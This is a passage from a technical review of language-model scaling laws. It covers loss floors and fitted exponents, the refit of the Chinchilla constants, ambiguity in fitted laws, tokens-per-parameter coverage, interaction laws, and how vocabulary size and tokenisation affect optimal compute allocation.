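Studies still define model size differently. Porian and colleagues report that the AI company DeepSeek compared three definitions in 2024 and found that the best predictor of large models' loss excluded the output layer but included the computation used for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of text. When Porian and colleagues added it to their own count, the total rose by 10 to 21 percent, depending on the model, but the exponents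 barely changed.

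## Fitting the same runs with and without a loss floor

Counting the vocabulary layers and shortening the warmup bring the 2020 allocation exponent close to Chinchilla's. The exponents for how fast the loss falls as compute grows also differ, at 0.050 in the 2020 study and 0.155 in Chinchilla. Most of this gap comes from the loss floor E, which the 2020 study left out.

### The slope of a line with no floor

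Suppose the best reachable loss follows the Chinchilla form, where K is a constant:

L = E + K/C^gamma

Differentiating gives C·dL/dC = −gamma·K/C^gamma, which equals −gamma·(L − E). Dividing by L turns this into the slope on a log-log plot:

local exponent = gamma·(L − E)/L

The slope of a straight line fitted without a floor is therefore gamma multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. If gamma is 0.178, as under the refitted Chinchilla constants, and a quarter of the loss is above the floor, the slope is about 0.045. This is close to Kaplan's 0.050, although the exponent of the underlying law is almost four times the fitted slope.

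The share of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, so the slope depends on the amount of compute. With the refitted constants, which include a floor of 1.817 nats, the law gives these values for models of the best size.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss (nats per token) | Share above the floor | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 48% | 0.085 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 29% | 0.051 |
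| 10^22 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.027 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 7% | 0.013 |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 3% | 0.006 |

The share is a quarter at about 3 × 10^20 operations, which is within the range of the Chinchilla sweeps.

Laws with and without a loss floor give similar predictions near the data but diverge far from it. At 10^22 operations the best model has 9 billion parameters and 184 billion training tokens. A power law without a floor that matches the loss and slope of the law with a floor at that point predicts a loss only 0.02 nats lower after a tenfold increase in compute. After a ten-thousandfold increase, to 10^26, it predicts 1.67 nats, while the law with a floor predicts 1.88. The lower prediction is below the fitted floor of 1.817, so no amount of compute could reach it under the law with a floor.

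This comparison understates the floorless line's error because it uses the slope at the last point. A real fit uses runs from a wide range of compute, and the slope is steeper for small runs. A line through the law's values at 10^19 and 10^22 has a slope of 0.045 and projects a loss of 1.41 nats at 10^26.

The formulas also give different estimates of the compute needed to lower the loss from 2.14 nats to 1.88: about 120 times more for the line with the gentler slope, and 10,000 times more for the law with a floor.

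### Refits of Pythia and of Kaplan's exponent

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size for six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with and without a loss floor (a constant term). All six were trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and raised the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They expect that the size exponent of 0.07 published by an OpenAI group in 2020 is too low because it was also fitted without a floor.

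An extra constant always helps a fit, and there were only six points, so some of that improvement was bound to happen. Every model in the set saw the same number of tokens, so the fitted constant includes both E and the loss from training on only 300 billion tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that extra loss would be about 0.13 nats. The curvature is real despite these caveats, and a straight line cannot fit it.

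Pearce and Song compared Kaplan's compute-loss exponent of 0.057, the value before the batch-size correction, with the 0.178 from the refitted constants. They fitted a power law with no floor to the same simulated training curves that had given them an allocation exponent close to Kaplan's. The compute-loss exponent was 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the original ones, which reduces the gap from Kaplan's value from 0.121 to about 0.01.

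Pearce and Song's simulation also explains why the 2020 line looked so straight. A law with a floor should bend visibly over such a wide range of sizes. In total compute, the refitted law's local exponent falls from 0.124 to 0.079 as the best model grows from 1 million to 100 million non-embedding parameters. In non-embedding compute, it barely changes, from 0.069 to 0.071, because leaving out the vocabulary layers greatly understates the compute used by the smallest runs and so flattens the steep end of the curve. Over the 2020 range, they found that the form without a floor fit better in non-embedding compute and the form with a floor fit better in total compute. They speculate that this is why Kaplan and colleagues chose the simpler formula.

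### The refit of the Chinchilla constants

All of these calculations rely on a floor of about 1.8 nats, which nobody can measure directly because it is the value a fitted curve approaches at model sizes and token counts that no one has tried. The best-known estimate comes from Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who did not have the original losses and recovered them from a published figure.

The figure shows each run as a coloured dot, with model size on one axis, compute on the other and the loss as colour. They read the positions and colours from the figure's vector file. The colour scale has 256 steps, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. They dropped five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the other 240.

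| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Size exponent alpha | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Data exponent beta | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |

Refitting changed the loss floor and the data exponent by several standard errors but hardly changed the size exponent. At the scale of the Chinchilla model, the original constants give an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refitted ones give about 20. The refitted value agrees with the original study's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

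Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Rounding beta to 0.28 in the Chinchilla paper inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens. More importantly, the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the starting point already met the optimiser's stopping criterion. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

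The same fault made the result look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting resampled data, but each refit also stopped near its starting point. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80 percent interval is about 0.05 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the analysis with data read more precisely from the figure and reports an interval 0.045 wide, with a central value of 0.50.

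The old constants were widely used by then. In their summary of the work, Besiroglu and colleagues note that the constants had been used in studies weighing training cost against the cost of running a model, and in some of Epoch AI's own forecasts.

### How an error in the floor moves the exponent

The refit raised both the loss floor and gamma, which went from 0.155 to 0.178. These changes go together because two laws that agree on the loss and its slope at some point inside the data must have the same value of gamma·(L − E) there. The law with the higher floor has a smaller L − E, so its gamma must be larger.

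At 3 × 10^20 operations, the loss under the refitted law is 0.61 nats above its floor. Lowering the floor by 0.1 would reduce gamma from 0.178 to 0.153. Lowering it by 0.124, to the original value, would give 0.148, compared with 0.155 in the original constants. The lower floor alone can therefore account for the difference between the two published values of gamma.

The fitted exponent affects compute budgets for larger models. Halving the loss above the floor multiplies the required resource by 2^(1/exponent) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). Two analyses of largely the same runs give gammas of 0.178 and 0.155, so halving that loss would take 49 times the compute under the first and 88 times under the second.

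The standard error of 0.03 on the floor is also too small, because it doesn't account for errors in the formula or for the effect of fitting choices. Videau and colleagues fitted the same formula to the same recovered data, but held out the largest runs and used a fitting rule that penalized outliers more heavily. They got a floor of 1.91, about three standard errors above 1.817.

Barkeshli and colleagues also dropped the assumption of a single data exponent and fitted a separate curve of loss against tokens for each model size in the recovered data. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across sizes, with a mean of 0.41 after they removed two extreme values. The separate curves had about a sixth of the mean squared error of the single Chinchilla formula, but many more adjustable constants. When they instead trained a small neural network to predict loss from size and data, they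 obtained a gamma of 0.16 and an allocation exponent of 0.482, compared with 0.178 and 0.513 from the single formula fitted to the same data.

### Different laws that fit the same runs

A standard error describes how much a best fit would change if the data were resampled. A fit can also be uncertain because very different constants match the existing data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched systematically for such constants.

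The usual fitting procedure starts an optimiser from many points and keeps the best result, but it can't guarantee that no better fit exists. A search that can guarantee this first rewrites the law so that raising any constant never lowers the predicted loss of any run. It then takes a box of possible constants, with a range for each. Setting every constant to its lowest value in the box gives the lowest prediction for each run, and setting every constant to its highest value gives the highest. If even the most favourable predictions within these bounds fit worse than a law already found, the search discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and checks each half. The same search can find the highest and lowest prediction among all laws that fit nearly as well as the best one.

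The first test used artificial data and a law with only a floor, an amplitude and one exponent. Two fitted laws, each with an error within 1 percent of the best possible, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted for reaching a given loss when extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data.

They then took four real sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and those for Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the full formula for size and data in the usual way. For each set, they searched for other laws that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the runs, these laws gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by 14-fold to 146-fold, depending on the set. A better optimiser would narrow these ranges, because the usual fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. But the search guaranteed to find the extremes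 was too slow for the full formula, so they used an ordinary one. It may have missed more extreme laws, so for the same fitting errors the true ranges are at least as wide as those reported.

A small range in loss corresponds to a wide range in compute because the loss curve is so flat near the floor. Under the refitted Chinchilla law at 10^26 operations, an error of 0.02 nats is about 1 percent of the loss, but lowering the loss by that much would take almost nine times the compute. The ranges are also computed as if every nearly optimal law were equally plausible, though a statistical model of the noise might rule some of them out.

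*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found the same weakness by fitting laws to separate batches of 128 runs, with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data and extrapolated successfully over one order of magnitude, but their floors varied widely. Comparing two kinds of model by extrapolating much further therefore mostly compares their estimated floors, which are unreliable until the runs are large enough for the loss to begin levelling off.

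### Runs along a single ratio of tokens to parameters

The choice of runs can make the problem worse. Many groups train all their models at one fixed number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because they intend to train the final model that way. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* why such runs cannot separate the effects of model size and data.

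If D = kN for every run, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/N^alpha + (B/k^beta)/N^beta

Both terms now depend on N alone. If alpha equals beta, they merge into one, (A + B/k^alpha)/N^alpha, and the runs determine only the sum in the bracket, so any split of it between the size and data terms fits equally well. In practice the exponents are close but not equal, so the runs determine the split in principle, but a tiny amount of noise is enough to change it. Kricheli and colleagues proved that this sensitivity grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. For their set of model sizes, with a gap of 0.06, the uncertainty in A was on the order of 10,000 times the uncertainty in the combined constant.

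Runs that all use 20 tokens per parameter can barely separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a one-billion-parameter model trained at this ratio has a size term of 0.357 nats and a data term of 0.356 nats. A second law with the same floor and no data term could have a size term of 0.713 nats for this model, with an exponent of 0.357. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws differ by at most 0.0003 nats between 100 million and 10 billion parameters. But if the one-billion-parameter model were trained on twice as many tokens, the first law predicts that its loss would drop by 0.08 nats, and the second predicts no drop.

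Runs with a wide spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios avoid this. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that a group can apply before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Of the 24 published studies whose designs they could reconstruct, 11 passed. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. IsoFLOP sweeps can also pass because they vary the ratio within every budget. A study that trained every model at a ratio of 100 failed.

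They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, to compare two designs. The first used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the second crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the second design had lower error on held-out runs in 97.3 percent of comparisons. For models trained on Wikipedia, the first design implied an allocation exponent of 0.36 and the second implied 0.68. The second design's exponent is not trustworthy here either, because its fit put the loss floor at zero, the lowest value the program allowed.

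The advantage in prediction has so far appeared only in these small models. Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public collections of training runs, some with models above a billion parameters, and the spread-out subsets gave better predictions only about half the time. Their argument about what a single ratio can determine is mathematical, so it holds at any model size. It is not yet known how much a wider design would improve predictions for large models.

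### A law in which size and data interact

The floor also depends on the shape of the formula, as the Skaling law of Videau and colleagues shows. This law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k before adding the floor.

They tested for an interaction between size and data without assuming a particular formula. At each point of the public grid, they fitted a smooth surface to the nearest runs and calculated the interaction from it. The Skaling law gives an interaction of the same sign whenever k is between 0 and 1, and their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the public grid and their own.

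The extra constant improved most predictions. On the public grid, the average error for models larger than any in the fit fell from 1.48 to 0.47 percent, and the error for runs with more tokens than any in the fit fell from 1.98 to 0.88 percent. On the grid that Videau and colleagues trained, the error fell from 0.83 to 0.39 percent for larger models and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent for runs with more tokens. The gain was largest when they fitted only runs that needed little compute, which were small models with any amount of data and larger models with little data. The error on the largest runs in their grid was then 14.6 percent with the Chinchilla law and 1.2 percent with the Skaling law.

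Fitting a different formula to the same runs changed the floor and the exponents substantially. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the fitted constants. For the Skaling law, gamma is k·alpha·beta/(alpha + beta).

| Runs | Law | E | alpha | beta | k | a | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grid | Chinchilla | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Public grid | Skaling | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
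| Own grid | Chinchilla | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Own grid | Skaling | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Videau and colleagues do not believe that the true floor is 0.03. They explain that a small k makes the loss fall more slowly at large scale, which looks much like approaching a floor E. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so they cannot tell from the data how much of the flattening is due to k and how much to E.

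They also fitted the law without the floor, using differences in loss between pairs of runs in which one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. The floor cancels in each difference, and they recovered it afterwards. This cut the Chinchilla law's error on the largest held-out runs of the public grid from 2.5 to 0.8 percent, which is lower than the Skaling law's error with either method. On their own grid the error fell less, from 5.2 to 3.7 percent, and the Skaling law's error was still much lower. A badly estimated floor therefore causes much of the Chinchilla law's error on the public grid but only some of it on their own. Neither result is firm, because the public grid had only seven of these held-out runs and their own had three.

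The evidence for an interaction is also weaker on the recovered Chinchilla runs, where k was 0.77 and the Skaling law predicted no better than the Chinchilla law overall. Videau and colleagues warn that poorly tuned learning rates and batch sizes can hide or distort an interaction, so part of the difference between datasets may come from how each group trained its models.

The reported hundredfold gap between the two laws' best ratios of tokens to parameters is larger than the gap in the paper's own figures. For the public grid at 2 × 10^25 operations, the Chinchilla law recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the Skaling law recommends 20 to 40, a gap of 10-fold to 19-fold. Even this is a long extrapolation, since 2 × 10^25 is nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid. The ratio grows with compute C as C^0.03 under the Chinchilla law and falls as C^−0.11 under the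 Skaling law, so the gap would reach a hundredfold only beyond 10^30 operations.

Whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute also depends on the data. On the public grid, the Skaling law's best ratio falls with compute, as it does in two estimates that used no formula, which gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. On the group's own grid, the Skaling law's alpha is larger than its beta, so its best ratio rises with compute, roughly as C^0.07.

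### How large a gap has to be

Even a fourfold difference between an exponent fitted with a loss floor and one fitted without it is not evidence that the models learn differently. Comparing two exponents fitted without a floor is little better unless the runs had similar losses. In the first table above, a single law gives an exponent without a floor of 0.085 at 10^18 operations and 0.027 at 10^22, so the range of compute alone can produce a threefold difference.

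For gamma above a floor, different analyses of the Chinchilla runs give 0.155, 0.16 and 0.178, and switching from the Chinchilla law to the Skaling law lowers gamma by about 0.06 on both grids. So if two studies use different formulas or fit their floors separately, a gap smaller than 0.06 between their exponents could come from the fitting. A study that uses one formula throughout can check a smaller gap by moving the floor and refitting. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) did this for models trained on both text and images. Lowering the assumed floor lowered every exponent, but with the floor at only 5 percent of its fitted value, the compute-loss exponent was still about twice as large for the multimodal loss (0.144) as for text (0.073). The ratio between the two exponents is therefore better evidence than either value.

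Individual size and data exponents have a standard error of about 0.02 when fitted to a set as large as the recovered Chinchilla runs. Exponents from two independent studies with that precision would need to differ by about 0.06 to rule out sampling noise, and both studies would have to use the same formula. On Videau and colleagues' grid, the size exponent is 0.34 under one law and 0.73 under the other for the same models.

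The allocation exponent is more stable. Given sampling error alone, two estimates need to differ by about 0.05 before the difference is meaningful, and changing the formula moved the exponent by 0.08 on one grid and 0.01 on the other. A difference of 0.1 is a reasonable threshold, provided that both studies covered a wide range of tokens per parameter and neither fit put its loss floor at a limit. Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 differ by 0.23, well above that threshold, while the difference of 0.04 between Chinchilla's own estimates of 0.46 and 0.50 is below it. Without a wide range of tokens per parameter, even a large difference can be meaningless, as with the 0.36 and 0.68 from the small Wikipedia models.

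Smaller differences can be meaningful within one study, because its runs share their data, model sizes and formula, so many errors affect both sides of a comparison equally and cancel. For example, Porian and colleagues found a drop of 0.03 on both of their datasets when they matched the learning-rate decay to each budget. Comparing two separate studies could not have revealed a change that small.

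## Changing the vocabulary or the tokeniser

Kaplan and colleagues assumed that changing the vocabulary only rescales the loss, but they used a single vocabulary and so could not test this. Later groups have trained families of models that differ mainly in how the text is tokenised. In their runs the exponents hardly changed, although the losses did not rescale by a single factor.

### What a larger vocabulary changes

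A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text takes fewer of them. Each prediction then covers more text and is harder, so the loss per token rises. The output layer also grows, because it has V × d parameters for a vocabulary of size V and a model of width d.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, measured the first of these effects. They trained about two dozen tokenisers, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 1,024,000, and fitted the number of tokens per character as

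f(V) = 0.0064·(ln V)² − 0.1581·ln V + 1.2047

This curve, unlike that of real tokenisers, turns upwards at a vocabulary size just over 200,000, so the paper holds f constant above that size. The table gives the values of f and the size of the output layer in a model of width 4,096, which is typical for 7 billion parameters.

| Vocabulary size V | Tokens per 1,000 characters | Tokens saved by doubling V | Output layer (million parameters) |
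|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 416 | 11% | 4 |
| 4,096 | 332 | 10% | 17 |
| 32,000 | 253 | 6% | 131 |
| 100,000 | 233 | 2% | 410 |
| 200,000 | 228 | none | 819 |

Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens shortens the tokenised text by about 10 percent but makes the output layer eight times larger. For a model with 7 billion parameters outside that layer, the larger layer adds more compute than the shorter text saves, so training on a given text takes 2 percent more compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters outside the layer and a width of 8,192, training takes about 7 percent less.

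Changing the vocabulary or the tokeniser does not affect the exponents as long as the vocabulary size V is the same across the runs. The number of training tokens D is then a fixed multiple, f, of the number of characters H, so only the constants of the Chinchilla law change. With a data exponent of 0.366, increasing V from 32,000 to 256,000 raises the data constant B by 4 percent when data is counted in characters.

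### Losses that can be compared across vocabularies

Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well, each with a total loss of 600 nats. The first has a vocabulary of 32,000 and splits the text into 253 tokens, so its loss is 2.37 nats per token. The second has a vocabulary of 256,000 and splits the text into 228 tokens, so its loss is 2.63 nats per token. The second model looks worse by loss per token, so this measure is only valid for ranking models that share a tokeniser.

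Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves the problem. Both models then have a loss of 0.60 nats (0.87 bits) per character. Loss per character (or per byte, which is nearly the same for English) can rank any two models on the same text, whatever their tokenisers. It isn't comparable across languages, because one language may need twice as many bytes as another for the same sentence.

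Tao and colleagues used a different correction, the unigram-normalised loss:

L_u = −(1/T)·Σ ln [ p(token | earlier tokens) / p(token) ]

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token) is the token's frequency in the corpus. If a token makes up one in a thousand of all tokens and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, it contributes −4.61 nats. L_u is therefore the ordinary loss minus the loss of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. It is negative for any model that makes good use of context.

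The correction works reasonably well. In experiments that varied only the vocabulary, models with a higher ordinary loss did better on seven benchmarks, while models with a higher L_u did worse, as they should. The correlation between L_u and bits per character was 0.989. But L_u is still an average over tokens. In the example above, the two models would have the same L_u only if the frequency-only loss were exactly 0.26 nats higher for the larger vocabulary. Nothing guarantees that, so loss per character is the safer choice for ranking tokenisers.

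Converting the loss to characters changes no exponent. Subtracting the frequency-only loss also leaves the exponents unchanged if the fit includes a loss floor, but it makes a fit without a floor impossible, because the resulting losses are negative and have no logarithm.

Tao and colleagues gave every model a context of 2,048 tokens, which is about 6,200 characters with a vocabulary of 4,096 and 8,800 with one of 96,256. Text is easier to predict when more text precedes it, so this favours large vocabularies. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context.

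### The best vocabulary for a compute budget

Tao and colleagues trained six sizes of model, with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary layers, and gave each size ten vocabularies from 4,096 to 96,256. At each compute budget they picked the combination with the lowest L_u, interpolating between runs to get more points, and fitted power laws through the winners:

- non-vocabulary parameters grow as C^0.50
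- vocabulary parameters (V × d) grow as C^0.42
- training characters grow as C^0.50

"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" finds that the optimal number of vocabulary parameters grows as compute to the power 0.42. Its exponent of 0.50 for model size is not independent evidence for Chinchilla, because the paper requires model size and training characters to have the same exponent, citing Chinchilla. Compute is roughly the product of the two, so equal exponents have to be close to one half.

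Their third method fits one formula to all the runs:

L_u = −E + A₁/N_nv^α₁ + A₂/N_v^α₂ + B/D^beta

where N_nv counts the non-vocabulary parameters and N_v the vocabulary parameters. They again set α₁ equal to beta, and the fit gave 0.447 for both and 0.671 for α₂. The allocation exponent is one half by construction here too. The vocabulary exponent can be checked against the first method. At a fixed budget, the best N_v balances the gain from a richer vocabulary against the training tokens it costs, which requires N_v^(1 + α₂) to grow in proportion to N·D^beta. If N and D both grow as C^0.5, N_v grows as C^0.43, close to the 0.42 from the first method.

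Much of this growth is bookkeeping. Total compute is

C = 6·(N_nv + V·d)·H·f(V)

Making V one percent larger raises the bracket by a percentage equal to the output layer's share of the parameters, and lowers f because the tokens get longer. Compute for a given text is lowest when the two percentage changes are equal in size. For Tao and colleagues' smallest model, with a width of 512, this happens at a vocabulary of about 10,000, where the output layer is about 14 percent of the model. For a model with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters and a width of 3,200, it happens at about 65,000, where the share is 7 percent. Between those two points, the vocabulary parameters grow as model size to the power 0.82. Tao and colleagues use this calculation as their second method and report 0.83. It requires no training runs, but it assumes that models of the same size reach the same loss on the same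 text whatever their vocabulary.

That assumption does not quite hold. Tao and colleagues used the calculation only for the growth rate and took the starting point from measured losses in a small model. They predict vocabulary sizes of 37,000 to 43,000 for 3 billion parameters, well below 65,000. A likely reason is that a large vocabulary contains many tokens that the model seldom sees in training.

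They tested the predictions with models of 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, comparing a vocabulary of 32,000 with the one their third method recommended.

| Training compute (operations) | Recommended V | Average score, V = 32,000 | Average score, recommended V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10^20 | 24,000 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 35,000 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| 2.3 × 10^21 | 43,000 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

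The scores are average accuracies on seven benchmarks, in percent. The recommended vocabulary scored higher in all three comparisons, including one where it was the smaller of the two. But the gains are 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the standard deviations on the individual benchmarks range from 0.5 to about 2 points. The test also compared the recommended size with only one alternative per budget, so it can't show that the recommended size was the best one.

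The best-known predictions extrapolate much further. Tao and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023), which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, should have had at least 216,000. For a Llama 3 model with 400 billion parameters, they predicted 487,000. Their f(V) is flat above 200,000, so a larger vocabulary no longer shortens the tokenised text. Any predicted benefit above that size comes entirely from the fitted vocabulary term, which is extrapolated from models with at most 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters and 96,256 tokens.

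### A vocabulary that grows with compute

A team that follows these laws increases V as its models grow, so f is no longer constant. Width grows roughly as the cube root of model size, or C^0.17, so vocabulary parameters that grow as C^0.42 imply that V grows as C^0.25. The recommended vocabulary sizes roughly match this rate, rising from 39,000 to 356,000 over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

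Since characters grow as C^0.50, the vocabulary size V grows as the square root of the character count H. Near a vocabulary of 32,000, one percent more vocabulary saves 0.10 percent of the tokens, so the token count D grows as H^0.95. A data exponent of 0.366 measured in tokens then becomes 0.348 in characters. Near a vocabulary of 4,096 the saving is larger and the exponent in characters is 0.34, while above 200,000 the two exponents agree. Studies that count tokens and studies that count characters can therefore report different data exponents for the same models, but the difference is at most about 0.03, which is too small to detect by comparing two independent fits.

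### Shorter tokens and single bytes

Changing V changes the length of the tokens and the cost of the output layer together. Limisiewicz and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated the two. They trained 988 models of a type called the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads and predicts single bytes but groups them into patches for most of its computation. They could set the average patch to anything from 1 to 12 bytes without altering the parameter count. They also trained 320 ordinary models with five tokenisers:

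- one token per character
- the Llama 3 tokeniser, which uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method that builds tokens by repeatedly merging frequent pairs
- the Llama 3 tokeniser with 75 percent of its vocabulary switched off
- the same with 90 percent switched off
- SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words

All five have output layers of broadly similar size, because the character vocabulary has 148,000 entries, Llama 3's has 128,000 and SuperBPE's has 200,000.

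They fitted the optimal amount of training data, in bytes, as a product of powers of compute and bytes per token, with both exponents free. For the ordinary models, data grew as C^0.50, so model size did too. For the patch-based models, the exponents were 0.475 for data and 0.525 for model size. These fits cover tokens from 1 to 12 bytes long and are better evidence for an allocation exponent near one half than the fit by Tao and colleagues.

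The best ratio of data to parameters stayed near 60 bytes per parameter, excluding parameters in the vocabulary layers, across all these tokenisers. In tokens, that is about 60 per parameter for characters, 13 for the Llama 3 tokeniser and 10 for SuperBPE. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is specific to tokens of about three or four bytes.

Bytes are not a natural unit of data either. Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a dummy byte between each pair of bytes in English text, which doubles the number of bytes and adds no information. The best ratio of training bytes to parameters rose from 62 to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the information mattered.

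The lowest losses they reached, in bits per byte, show how the choice of token affects the slope.

| Training compute (operations) | Characters | BPE, 90% switched off | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10^20 | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Slope with no floor | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

The last row is the slope of a straight line between the first and last budgets on log-log axes. The slope is one and a half times as steep for character models as for BPE models.

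The floor accounts for most of this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Byte Language Models* that a lossless tokeniser cannot change the total entropy of a text, so the floor in bits per byte must be the same for characters and BPE. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.68, and subtracting it from both columns gives exponents of 0.18 and 0.16. With a floor of 0.77, both exponents are 0.25, and the loss above the floor is about 1.6 times as large for characters as for BPE at every budget in the study. On this reading, character models follow the same curve as BPE models but need a larger budget to reach the same loss.

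By interpolation between budgets, the character models needed about eight times as much compute as the BPE models to reach the same loss at 10^20 operations, and about six times as much at 2 × 10^21. This ratio, called the compute multiple, would stay constant if the exponents were identical. Its mild decline suggests that long tokens lose some of their advantage as budgets grow. Limisiewicz and colleagues found the same trend with their own formula, which has one compute-loss exponent for all the tokenisers (0.181 for the ordinary models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.135 to 0.226) and a penalty for tokens that differ from the best length. The best length falls slowly with compute, from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21 in the patch-based models.

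How fast the best token size falls is uncertain. The fit to the ordinary models falls much faster, reaching a single byte by about 6 × 10^24 operations when extrapolated. The fit to the patch-based models still gives about 2.5 bytes at that scale. Both fits show a decline, but neither should guide the design of a model thousands of times larger than those in the study.

Wang and colleagues trained models directly on bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, and compared them with subword models that had a vocabulary of 49,152. The byte models reached a lower loss per byte when the number of parameters was the same, but the subword models always had the lower loss when compute was the same. The two comparisons differ because a byte model runs its parameters several times more often on the same text. Running the layers of the subword models four times closed most of the gap at equal parameters. The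 byte models also had a large advantage that loss does not capture. They scored above 99 percent at every size on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word manipulation, while the subword models went from 70 percent at 200 million parameters to 81 percent at 3 billion.

Their loss measurements also show that many of the byte model's extra predictions are easy. In the billion-parameter byte model, 57 percent of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, compared with 16 percent of the text in the subword model. Most of the loss came at the start of words and word fragments. Averaging the byte losses over each subword token gave nearly the same distribution as the subword model's losses, so the tokeniser had mostly regrouped the same information.

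Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best amount of data did not depend on token length, whereas Wang and colleagues found that byte models do best with about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as subword models. But their byte models differed from the subword models in more than their tokens. They read four bytes at a time for the first 30 percent of training and had extra embeddings for short runs of bytes. The factor of 3.2 therefore reflects these differences as well as the change of tokens.

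Tao and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a vocabulary of 256 might hold byte models back, especially large ones. In the 2026 results, byte models needed extra compute, but this handicap shrank or stayed level with scale.

### Whether large vocabularies still pay

Vocabulary size has had small effects on loss in runs since 2025. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) covers vocabularies from 8,000 to 262,000. In models of about 100 million parameters, the loss per byte varied by less than 2 percent across that range and was lowest at 16,000. At 1.5 billion parameters it was lowest at 65,000, by 0.9 percent, and slightly worse at 262,000. The best vocabulary size therefore grew by a factor of four as the model grew by a factor of 15, which agrees with the square-root growth that Tao and colleagues predicted. The best sizes themselves agree less well, since their figure was about 40,000 for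 a model twice as large.

According to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a larger vocabulary lowers the loss on frequent words but raises it on rare tokens. Adding parameters elsewhere in the model gives the same gain on frequent words without raising the loss on rare tokens.

In the largest runs by Limisiewicz and colleagues, at 2 × 10^21 operations, the Llama 3 tokeniser with 90 percent of its vocabulary switched off scored 0.847 bits per byte, marginally better than the full tokeniser's 0.848. Both used the compute for the full output layer. The difference is tiny, but it further weakens the case for Tao and colleagues' law, which predicts that the full vocabulary should do better.

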